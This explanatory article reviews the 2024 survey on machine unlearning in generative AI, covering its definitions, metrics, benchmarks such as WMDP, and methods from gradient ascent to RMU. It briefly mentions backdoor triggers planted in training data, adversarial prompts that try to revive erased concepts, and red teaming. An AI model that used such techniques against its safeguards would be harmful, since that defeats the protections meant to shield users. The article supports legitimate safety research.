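# Machine Unlearning in Generative AI: the 2024 survey by Zheyuan Liu and colleagues

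## What does the survey count as unlearning, and how does it measure success?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses the effect of chosen data, knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on that record. Generative models, which produce text or images, learn from collections too large for anyone to read through, so developers often discover only after training that a model can reproduce someone's private details or pages of a novel.

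### Deletion and the retrained model

The legal pressure came first from Europe, where the European Union's top court affirmed a "right to be forgotten" in 2014. It lets people ask a search engine to drop results that appear under their names. Google had removed more than 170,000 links by that October, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, and had received more than 250,000 requests by July 2015.

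In 2015, Cao and Yang took up the same demand for learning systems in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems to forget a piece of data together with its "lineage", meaning whatever the system had derived from it. Their motives included security as well as privacy. If an attacker slips hand-made examples into an anomaly detector's training data, the detector has to forget them before it is secure again. Their method converts a learning system into a form that takes updates piece by piece, so that an operator can remove one record's contribution without retraining from scratch.

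Removing a record's influence from a large neural network is harder, and later work split into exact and approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning must produce a model that behaves identically to one that never saw the deleted data. The simplest method is to retrain the model without that data. Another method, which takes less computation, is to divide the data into parts from the start, train a separate small model on each, and retrain only the one that saw the deleted record. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model and aims only for a close match. Both approaches use the retrained model as the standard for success. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Liu, 2024) keeps this standard even for today's large models, saying that the result should be equivalent to a retrained model, or at least behave like one.

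"Close" has a precise meaning here. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate the usual definition, which borrows from the mathematics of data privacy. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the records to delete, $A(D \setminus S)$ the model that retraining without $S$ produces, and $U$ the unlearned model. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so both are random. For every set $R$ of possible models, the definition requires

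$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

If retraining produces a certain kind of model 20% of the time, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, unlearning must produce that kind between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. When $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, retraining and unlearning produce the same distribution of models, and unlearning is exact.

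By this standard, a model can forget a record and still predict it correctly. If a model retrained without $S$ could guess the answer from the other data, the unlearned model should too. Unlearning has to remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on $S$.

### A forget set made of outputs

*Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) moves away from that standard. Its five authors, four at the University of Notre Dame and one at the University of Pennsylvania, posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 30 July 2024. The survey covers image generators, language models and multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text. It does not seem to have been published in a journal. As of May 2025, its arXiv record had a single version and no journal reference, and Zheyuan Liu's web page listed it only as an arXiv release, while giving conference venues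 for his other papers.

Liu and colleagues compare their work with six earlier surveys in a table of ticks and crosses. None of the six gets a tick for multimodal models, benchmarks, or two uses the authors care about, reducing hallucination (plausible but false output) and reducing bias. None gets one for "generalizability" either, though that column is a little unfair because it is part of the framework the survey itself proposes. Liu and colleagues also get the history slightly out of order when they write that the 2015 proposal responded to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and California passed its act in 2018. Both laws did drive the research that followed, and Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) write in *Forget Me Not?* that generative AI challenges compliance with them "with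 increasing intensity".

The survey's main contribution is a new definition of the forget set, the thing that the model should lose. Classically this is a list of training examples, each an input $x_f$ with its output $y_f$. Liu and colleagues replace it with

$$D_f = \{(x, y_f) \mid \forall x\}$$

that is, an unwanted output paired with every prompt that might produce it. Their example is a language model trained on bank data. The bank does not want it to state a certain customer's income, whether someone asks for that customer's income by name or says "tell me the income of someone you know". The prompt has stopped mattering, so the set shortens to a list of outputs, $\{y_f\}$.

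An unwanted output doesn't have to come from the training data. A developer who wants a model to stop giving harmful instructions can write or collect examples of such instructions without knowing what the model was trained on, so a large forget set is easy to build. But "retrain without the forget set" is then no longer a definite procedure, because the training data may contain none of these examples.

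The authors therefore set three objectives. They divide the data into a seen forget set $\tilde{D}_f$ (unwanted outputs that occur in the training data), an unseen forget set $\hat{D}_f$ (the other unwanted outputs) and a retain set $D_r$ (the rest of the training data). With $g$ for the original model, $g^*$ for the unlearned one, and $I(\cdot)$ equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

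$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}_f|} \sum_{y_f \in \tilde{D}_f} I\big(g^*(x) \ne y_f \ \text{for all } x\big)$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} I\big(g^*(x) = g(x)\big)$$

$$\text{Generalizability} = \frac{1}{|\hat{D}_f|} \sum_{y_f \in \hat{D}_f} I\big(g^*(x) \ne y_f \ \text{for all } x\big)$$

Suppose the bank lists 10 statements from its data that the model must never make, and after unlearning the model no longer makes 9 of them, so accuracy is 0.9. Of 100 ordinary questions, 94 get the same answer as before, so locality is 0.94. The bank also holds 20 unwanted statements that were not in the training data, and the model avoids 12 of them, so generalizability is 0.6. There is no rule for combining the three scores, and it is easy to score well on any one of them alone. A model that returns an empty response to every prompt scores 1 on accuracy and generalizability,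 and an untouched model scores 1 on locality.

### What follows from the formulas

The bank in that example could not measure the 0.9. Accuracy requires that *no* prompt brings out the statement, and the bank can only try some prompts. One success by a tester would lower the score to 0.8, but no number of failed attempts can confirm 0.9, so every reported accuracy is an upper limit. Read literally, the condition also covers a prompt that contains the unwanted sentence and tells the model to copy it. Any competent language model can do that, so every useful model would have an accuracy of zero. The formula needs some restriction on the prompts but does not include one.

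Matching is also exact, so a model passes if it no longer outputs "her income is $84,000" but still outputs "she earns eighty-four thousand a year". For locality, this means that a harmless change of wording counts as damage. Many chatbots pick their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would fail to match its own earlier output.

Liu and colleagues state that locality compares the unlearned model's answers with the original model's, whether or not those were correct. If the original model gave the wrong date for a battle, the unlearned model must repeat that date to keep its locality score, and correcting it lowers the score.

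Accuracy also lacks a baseline. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the original model might never have produced a given unwanted output. If the bank's model could make only 4 of the 10 statements before unlearning, its score started at 0.6, and a score of 0.9 means that unlearning removed 3.

### From formulas to tests

In practice, researchers replace the formulas with measurements suited to each use, which the survey collects. For safety, they use a classifier or another language model, such as GPT-4, to detect harmful outputs, and a nudity detector for images. For hallucination, they check answers against factual datasets. For bias, they compare the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped and unstereotyped versions of a sentence. For privacy and copyright, they measure how much text the model has memorised, or run a membership inference attack, in which they try to infer from the model's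 behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.

These substitutes are reasonable, but some measure something different from the formula they stand for. Locality is the clearest case. Language models are usually tested for it with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which the survey also uses in its illustrative comparison of four methods on LLaMA2-7B. Because MMLU only counts correct answers, a model could change hundreds of answers and keep the same score. The test would then show perfect locality even though locality was poor by the formula.

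The survey also uses "generalizability" in two senses. Its formula applies the term to new *outputs*, because accuracy already covers every prompt for the known ones. But when Liu and colleagues describe how researchers test generalizability, they mostly mean new *prompts*, such as harmful questions that the unlearning procedure did not use. Readers should check which sense a generalizability score in this literature refers to.

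The survey names one benchmark for image generators and two for language models:

- UnlearnCanvas tests whether an image generator can drop a style or an object, Van Gogh's manner for example, while still drawing everything else.
- TOFU consists of 200 profiles of invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from the benchmark's own training data.
- WMDP has more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Lower scores after unlearning are better.

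TOFU and WMDP define success differently. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, point out that TOFU's main score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. It takes the probability each model gives to the correct answer relative to wrong alternatives, then tests statistically whether the two sets of ratios differ. WMDP has no retrained model and no defined set of training data to delete. The original TOFU therefore follows the classical approach that the survey set out to revise, while WMDP is closer to the survey's own definition. Yoon and colleagues add that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and check only whether the unlearned model has stopped giving the old answers, which makes it another test of outputs.

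The survey lists five benchmarks for multimodal models, and none of them measures forgetting. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and three others also concern hallucination or the informativeness of answers. The fifth, LLaVA Bench, rates how helpful a model's answers are.

Four of the survey's five authors helped fill this gap within months. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced 500 profiles of fictitious people with computer-generated faces and 153 profiles of real celebrities. Each profile has 14 questions, half with a picture and half in text alone. The team first trained two open models on the fictitious profiles, then tried to make the models forget 5%, 10% or 15% of these people. Four sets of questions measure the result: one on the forgotten people, one on the same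 people with reworded questions and altered photographs, one on the fictitious people the models should still know, and one on the celebrities, who were not included in either step.

The main finding is that the form of data that worked best depended on the task. With gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, text alone removed more when the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, while pictures and text together worked better on multiple-choice questions that came with a picture. The team does not explain this pattern.

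The damage elsewhere is at least as striking. These are the results for gradient ascent on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 5% of the profiles to forget:

| Questions about | Multiple choice, before → after | Factual quality of written answers (1–10), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People to forget | 51.7% → 44.4% | 6.78 → 3.38 |
| People to retain | 46.1% → 39.1% | 6.41 → 2.97 |
| Celebrities | 51.8% → 45.6% | 5.47 → 3.42 |

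On these measures, the model lost about as much knowledge of the people it should have remembered as of the people it should have forgotten. That looks more like general harm than selective removal. Telling the model in its instructions not to reveal private information did far less harm (the score for celebrity answers stayed at 51.6%), but it also hid less of that information.

The main results include no model trained without the forgotten profiles, so it is hard to judge how good 44.4% is. A model that had never seen these people might still guess some answers correctly from a face or a name. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a later survey that Zheyuan Liu co-wrote, still lists reliable evaluation as one of the field's key gaps.

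### The dispute over the word

Two 2026 papers object that "unlearning" now refers to more than one problem. They agree on much of the diagnosis but reserve the term for opposite halves of the field.

Triantafillou and colleagues propose the term "untraining" for the classical task of reversing the effect of particular examples, and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. The target of untraining is a model retrained without the forget set $S$, while the target of unlearning is a model retrained without $S^{\text{full}}$, the set of all training examples of the concept. The developer may hold only a few of the examples in $S^{\text{full}}$.

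In their illustration, a model has learned to recognise circles, stars and other shapes, and the forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises circles because it had plenty of others to learn from, but it fails on the star because stars were rare. After perfect unlearning of "circle or star", it fails on all circles and stars. Untraining therefore requires a much smaller change to the model than unlearning does, even though the forget set is the same. In the extreme case where no example in the forget set made a difference, either by itself or to the rest, the right way to untrain is to leave the model unchanged.

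A membership inference attack, one of the survey's tests, is a fair check on untraining but weak evidence that a dangerous concept is gone, because the attack can fail on the examples in the forget set while the model keeps everything it learned from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods that worked when developers had found every bad example failed badly when they had found only some. They discuss a study of gradient ascent and a related method in which the model stopped producing the target sentence but produced paraphrases of it, which exact matching would miss.

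In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon and colleagues propose a narrower definition. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They would name other methods for what they do, whether that is suppressing certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal representations, editing facts, training refusals, or filtering a system from outside. They argue that a goal like "forget harmful behaviour" depends on someone's policy. A training set can't determine whether that goal covers only step-by-step instructions for a bomb or the relevant chemistry as well. Nor can it determine whether a model meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

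Liu and colleagues also worry that a model may keep abilities it gained from examples it has since unlearned. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning data without permission and then has to make the model unlearn it. The model might refuse every question from that dataset yet still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. It would then satisfy the survey's accuracy formula but fall far short of the retraining standard.

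The survey gives five uses for unlearning, and the two proposals classify them differently. Triantafillou and colleagues class deleting a user's data or specified copyrighted passages as untraining, and removing dangerous knowledge, nudity or an artist's style as unlearning. Removing toxic or biased material seems to fit their definition of unlearning too. For Yoon and colleagues, only deleting specified data can count as unlearning, whether for privacy or copyright, and only if the method aims to match a retrained model. They class safety work as suppression, refusal or alignment (shaping a model's behaviour to fit human intentions). Reducing hallucination is hard to classify under either proposal, because there is no retrained model to aim for unless someone can identify the training examples behind a false answer. In-context unlearning, the smaller of the survey's two categories of method,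 changes the prompt but not the model's parameters. Yoon and colleagues would class it as external control of a system that has not unlearned anything.

There is still a good case for the broad definition, and Yoon and colleagues set out much of it before replying. In many products the danger is exposure, and the bank's customer needs to know that nobody can get her income out of the model. Retraining a leading model to obtain a reference is often too expensive, and outside researchers rarely have the training data. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge may not know which documents it came from. The retrained model can also be the wrong target, because it may invent an answer where it has lost the evidence, or give the correct one because the same fact appears elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues answer that these are separate goals and need separate names, though they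 would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers specified in each paper which guarantee they were offering and tested for it.

That compromise seems right, because the same model can pass one standard and fail the other. If the customer's income was also in a newspaper article that stays in the training data, a model retrained without the bank's records may still state it. That would be a failure by the survey's standard but correct by Yoon and colleagues' standard. If the developer instead teaches the model to refuse every question about her, and no prompt gets round the refusal, the model scores perfectly on the survey's accuracy measure, even though the bank's records may still influence it as much as before.

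## How do the methods it sorts work?

Liu and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they change the model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training. "Parameter optimization" changes existing parameters or adds new ones, while "in-context unlearning" changes only the model's input. The survey's summary table splits parameter optimization into seven strategies and has a single row for in-context unlearning.

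### Training in reverse

Ordinary training lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data, by moving the parameters $\theta$ a small step against the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest). Gradient ascent applies the same step to the forget set with the sign reversed:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

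Here $\lambda$ sets the size of each step. If training made "$84,000" a likely answer to a question about the bank customer's income, these steps make it unlikely.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise forever. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyze a simple classifier whose parameter updates are proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer to forget. At $p = 0.9$ the update is a tenth of its maximum size, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 99%. The updates therefore grow as the model forgets and stay close to their maximum when there is nothing left to remove. Other answers depend on the same parameters, so they get worse too. When the team used gradient ascent to forget 1% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, the result was best at the sixth step and then fell sharply. Stopping early helps,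 but they found no pattern in when to stop.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats every item in the forget set as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Let $r$ be the unwanted answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

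$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, which limits how much training can reduce it by making the answer less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the gradient for each example is gradient ascent's multiplied by $2r/(1+r)$. That factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before ($r = 0.1$). As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for every $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

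Zhang and colleagues also prove that under gradient ascent, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$, while under NPO it grows like $\log t$. This is what they mean when they call collapse under NPO "exponentially slower". Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies $t$ by 100 but only doubles $\log t$. The proof covers logistic regression, a much simpler two-class model, with no more forget examples than input dimensions and with examples that barely overlap, though the survey presents the result as one about large language models. Because $\log t$ keeps growing, the theorem shows that the drift is slower under NPO, not that it stops.

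In experiments on the language model LLaMA2-7B, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that made the model forget 10% of TOFU's authors well enough to pass the benchmark's comparison with a retrained model while keeping most of its general ability. After the researchers retuned the balance between NPO and retain-set training, the method also passed at 50% and 90%. They were surprised that giving the retain set moderate weight also improved forgetting. They suspect that retain-set training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which would explain why the model gave fluent wrong answers, whereas gradient ascent produced gibberish.

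### Training towards a different target

The survey's second strategy uses ordinary gradient descent and changes what the model learns to produce. Its best-known example for images is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). ESD is designed to remove a style, an object or nudity given only the concept's name.

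A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting which part of the image is noise, so that it can subtract some. It can make this prediction with a text prompt or without one, and the difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. Image generators normally exaggerate that pull. ESD trains the model to go the opposite way when the prompt names the unwanted concept $c$:

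$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

The left side is the new model's prediction for the noisy image $x_t$ at step $t$. The predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, $\theta^*$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the unlearning. Suppose that, at one point in the image, the original model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the new target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, whereas normal generation with a guidance strength of 2 would have used 0.8. The target is a fixed number for any given noisy image, so training can stop once the model reaches it. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point. The method doesn't need a collection of Van Gogh pictures, because the model generates its own half-finished images from the name.

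The effect of ESD depends heavily on which parameters it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt affect the image. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly spares other painters. ESD-u trains the other layers and removes the visual concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This works well for removing nudity, which often appears unrequested, but for Van Gogh it also removed parts of his style from other artists' work. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly uses ESD-x because ESD-u can badly damage concepts that should stay. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still uses ESD-x for comparison.

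As Liu and colleagues describe it, Kumari and colleagues' method trains the generator to draw a chosen substitute when the prompt names the target concept. Some other methods in this group instead push the generator away from the concept.

### Splitting the data and borrowing other models

Data sharding has to be set up before the first training run. It is based on SISA, the form of exact unlearning that keeps a separate model for each part of the data and combines their outputs. With ten equal parts, deleting one record means retraining on a tenth of the data. But ten large language models would take a great deal of storage and computation, and Liu and colleagues call direct use of SISA on generative models infeasible. One adaptation keeps a single main model and several "teachers", each trained on part of the data. After a deletion request, the main model trains on the average prediction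 of the teachers that were not trained on the deleted text. This takes less computation to use but loses SISA's guarantee of exact unlearning. For images, Dai and Gifford train an ensemble of diffusion models on different subsets and leave out the ones trained on a given picture.

Knowledge distillation normally means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". One method the survey describes raises the teacher's probabilities for alternatives to a memorised word, then trains the student on the altered predictions. For models whose parameters can't be accessed, the survey gives the example of offset unlearning. This method takes the difference between two small models' logits, the scores that a language model turns into word probabilities, and adds it to the large model's logits.

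Suppose the large model gives "$84,000" a score of 5 and "unknown" a score of 3, and these are the only options. It then picks the income 88% of the time. If the difference between the small models' scores is −4 for the income and 0 for "unknown", adding it gives totals of 1 and 3, and the income's probability falls to 12%. The method trains only the small models and leaves the large one unchanged, so "parameter optimization" is an odd heading for it. Anyone who can query the large model without the small ones still gets the income 88% of the time.

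All the survey's distillation examples are text models, but image versions now exist. *PECKER* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses distillation on diffusion models. It trains the generator to treat the class to forget as another class, so that a request for an aeroplane gradually starts to produce a car. For the forgotten class, it updates only the parameters with the largest gradients on that class, which shortens training.

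### Adding layers

A developer can also freeze the original model and insert new layers that learn to forget. EUL does this for language models by placing an "unlearning layer" after the feed-forward part of a transformer block, the standard building unit of these models. Each deletion request gets its own layer. EUL then merges them into one whose outputs on each request's data stay as close as possible to those of the separate layers. If $X_i$ holds the inputs for request $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its layer, the merged layer is

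$$\theta_m = \Big(\sum_i X_i^{\top} X_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i X_i^{\top} X_i\,\theta_i$$

When each layer has a single weight, the merged weight is a weighted average. If two layers have weights 2 and 5, and their data count for 1 and 3, the merged weight is $(1 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 5)/(1 + 3) = 4.25$. A request with little data therefore has less influence on the merged layer.

Receler applies the idea to image generators. It adds small "erasers" to the outputs of the cross-attention layers and trains them on the same target as ESD. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, it also trains against adversarial prompts, which try to bring the concept back, and penalises changes that spread beyond the concept. Both EUL and Receler protect unrelated abilities by leaving the original parameters intact, but this means that someone with the full set of files can recover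 the original model by removing the added layers.

### Subtracting what the model learned

Task vectors treat a skill as a direction in the space of parameters. Fine-tune a model $\theta$ on some task to get $\theta_{ft}$, and the task vector is the difference, $\tau = \theta_{ft} - \theta$. To remove the skill, subtract it from the original model:

$$\theta_u = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

If fine-tuning on toxic text moves one parameter from 0.50 to 0.58, then $\tau = 0.08$ for that parameter. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting $\lambda\tau$ from the original 0.50 gives 0.42 in the unlearned model. The method relies on the assumption that this subtraction removes the skill learned in fine-tuning and little else.

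SKU, which Zheyuan Liu and several of his survey co-authors developed, uses this to remove harmful knowledge. It trains a copy of the model to become more harmful, then subtracts the resulting changes from the original. Training only by gradient descent avoids the runaway steps of gradient ascent. Repeated subtraction can still harm the model, and Liu and colleagues cite later work on copyright that found the approach unstable when deletion requests arrive one after another.

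Adapter negation, which the survey calls "parameter-efficient module operation", does the same with a small add-on instead of a whole set of parameters. A common adapter, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. If the adapter was trained to produce toxic text, changing the sign of $B$ reverses the update, giving $W - BA$. Changing both signs leaves the update unchanged, because $(-B)(-A) = BA$.

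A toxic adapter has usually learned some ordinary language along with the toxicity, and plain negation removes both. The Ext-Sub method therefore trains a second adapter on good examples, identifies the abilities the two share, and subtracts only the part of the toxic adapter that isn't shared.

### Changing only the prompt

In-context unlearning relies on language models' ability to pick up patterns from examples in a prompt. The survey's main example, ICUL, is designed for classification. Suppose a model must forget a film review labelled "positive". The operator writes a prompt that begins with that review labelled "negative", adds several other reviews with their correct labels, and ends with the new review to classify. The false label counteracts what the model learned from the original. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works through a company's online interface.

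The operator has to keep the review and send it with every query, which is awkward if its author asked for deletion. The method also works only on data with a label to flip, such as a review, and the sentence stating the bank customer's income has none. Larimar, the other method in this group, connects the model to an external memory where an operator can write or erase facts, but erasing an entry there does not erase what the model learned in training.

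### The survey's scorecard

Liu and colleagues rate each strategy on their three objectives: accuracy (the model no longer produces the known unwanted outputs), locality (its other answers stay the same) and generalizability (it also avoids new unwanted outputs).

| Strategy | Example | Accuracy | Locality | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, with reverse loss | Gradient ascent, NPO | ✓ | – | ✓ |
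| Gradient-based, without reverse loss | ESD | – | ✓ | – |
| Data sharding | SISA variants | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Knowledge distillation | Offset unlearning | – | ✓ | – |
| Extra learnable layers | EUL, Receler | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Task vector | SKU | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Adapter negation | LoRA negation | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| In-context unlearning | ICUL | ✓ | ✓ | – |

The survey gives no scoring procedure for the ticks. According to the caption, a tick shows a property at which a strategy "excels", but no threshold, dataset or count of studies is given. The survey's one direct comparison covers four methods, all from the gradient-ascent and task-vector rows. The ticks are best read as the authors' impressions of the literature.

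Some of the ticks in the survey's table are hard to reconcile with how the methods work. NPO shares a row with plain gradient ascent, so it gets no tick for locality, although it was invented to preserve the model's other abilities. ESD and Receler train towards the same target, but only Receler's row has a tick for accuracy.

The accuracy tick for in-context unlearning is the most debatable. Liu and colleagues write that these methods change only the immediate output and leave the unwanted knowledge in the parameters. The tick still fits their definition of accuracy, which concerns only outputs. But it can apply only to the system with the special prompt added, because the underlying model is unchanged. The tick therefore doesn't help a reader who needs the knowledge removed from the model.

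### Later ways of sorting the field

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, propose a different scheme, which describes each unlearning problem by its target event (what should disappear), its operator (how the method changes the model's outputs) and its evaluation protocol. A target can be a specific item, an identity, a concept or style, a relation between two things, or a behaviour. The bank's problem is a relation, because the model may retain information about the customer and about incomes in general but must not link the customer to her own income.

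They then write unlearning as a constrained choice. With $P$ for the original model's distribution of outputs and $Q$ for the new one, the aim is

$$\min_Q \; D(Q, P) + \mu\, C(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(Q) \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ measures how far the harmless answers have moved, $C$ is the cost, $\mu$ sets how much the cost matters, and $R$ is the rate of unwanted output under the worst of a *stated* set of query types. That stated set supplies the restriction on prompts that the 2024 survey's accuracy formula lacks. $D$ can also give extra weight to the target's near neighbours, where unlearning tends to do the most collateral damage.

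The operators do not follow the older categories. Feng and colleagues class NPO as preference steering, separate from gradient ascent, and group task vectors with adapters as arithmetic on models. They place offset unlearning with prompt methods under control of inputs and decoding, a better fit than parameter optimization. Their scheme also includes representation editing, which changes a model's internal activity. The scheme is less useful for understanding how a particular image method works, since it puts operators as different as gradient ascent and ESD in the same family.

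In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) sort methods for removing single concepts from image generators into fine-tuning, weight editing and pruning. Some weight-editing methods solve an equation for the new cross-attention matrices, without a training loop. The team's own method removes 50 concepts this way in 120 seconds. The 2024 survey has no row for methods that solve for the weights this way.

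### The missing method

Liu and colleagues describe WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, but not the unlearning method published with it. That method became known as RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works on activations, the numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next. In simplified form, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|M(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^2$$

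where $M$ gives the activations of the model in training at a chosen layer and $M_0$ those of the frozen original. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text $x_f$ towards a random direction $u$, fixed in advance, with $c$ setting the distance. The second holds the activations for ordinary text $x_r$ where they were, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Later layers then receive meaningless input whenever the subject is hazardous.

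One version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls the method CUT and uses a meaningful direction instead of a random one. To find that direction, CUT takes the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and subtracts those for "You are an expert at" it. It then pushes the model's activations for hazardous text in that direction. The team argued that this was more precise than using a generic direction, but others adopted the random version.

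The omission matters because CUT did far better than LLMU, a method the survey does describe, which combines gradient ascent with two other terms. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, CUT lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 57.0%. LLMU lowered the biology score only to 59.5% and the MMLU score to 45.2%.

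In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain that the shifted activations lower the model's confidence in its next words, so it produces wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. To address this, they propose Adaptive RMU, which replaces RMU's fixed length for the random target with one proportional to the length of the original activations.

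RMU has since become a standard starting point for new methods. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both RMU and its adaptive version. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as efficient and scalable but criticizes it for disturbing all features of an activation alike, including those shared with harmless knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) says that RMU requires a lot of computation, because it still needs gradients and passes through both datasets, and that its changes to the weights are hard to interpret.

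## What does it expect unlearning to do for safety, and has that held up?

Liu and colleagues give five uses for unlearning: safety alignment, privacy, copyright, reducing hallucination and reducing bias. They mostly use "safety" to mean stopping a model from writing harmful or illegal text on request, or from generating nudity. The datasets they list for safety contain toxic comments from news sites, harmful answers to questions, dialogues in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot, and captioned images from the web. The survey covers knowledge that could help someone make a weapon mainly through WMDP, which it describes as a benchmark but leaves out of its discussion of safety.

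Harmful output and dangerous knowledge need different treatment. An insult does harm only when the model produces it, so stopping the output is enough. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous remains a risk as long as someone can extract it from the model.

The other uses are just as mixed. For privacy, the survey includes DeMem, a method that rewards a model for paraphrasing memorised text. That might help with a copyrighted paragraph, but a paraphrase of the bank customer's record still reveals her income. Copyright and privacy overlap for image generators, where an artist's style and a person's face are both concepts to remove. For hallucination, the aim is only to stop the wrong answer, whether or not the model then gives the right one. The survey also puts a defence against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training data) under hallucination, although backdoors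 are a security problem. One of the bias methods, FairSISA, corrects the outputs of a group of models after the models generate them.

### Can it replace human feedback?

The survey's largest claim about safety is that unlearning is "an effective alternative" to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Liu and colleagues argue that RLHF is expensive because it takes many professional annotators and hours or days of computing. They write that unlearning needs only examples of what to avoid. Collecting these from user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) is cheaper than getting good answers from annotators, and the training takes about as much computing as fine-tuning.

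The claim about computing looks right. Liu, Dou and colleagues introduced SKU, the method that trains a copy of a model to be harmful and subtracts the changes, in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024). They applied it to LLaMA2-7B with at most 1,000 training steps on four GPUs. The survey's five authors all worked on this paper.

The supply of examples is less of an advantage than it seems. SKU's harmful answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of expert comparisons, so somebody had already paid for the annotation. SKU also needed ordinary examples. When the team left out the part of training that uses them, the share of harmful answers from LLaMA2-7B rose from 3% to 5.5%, and its ordinary answers became less fluent. User reports are also limited to the failures users notice.

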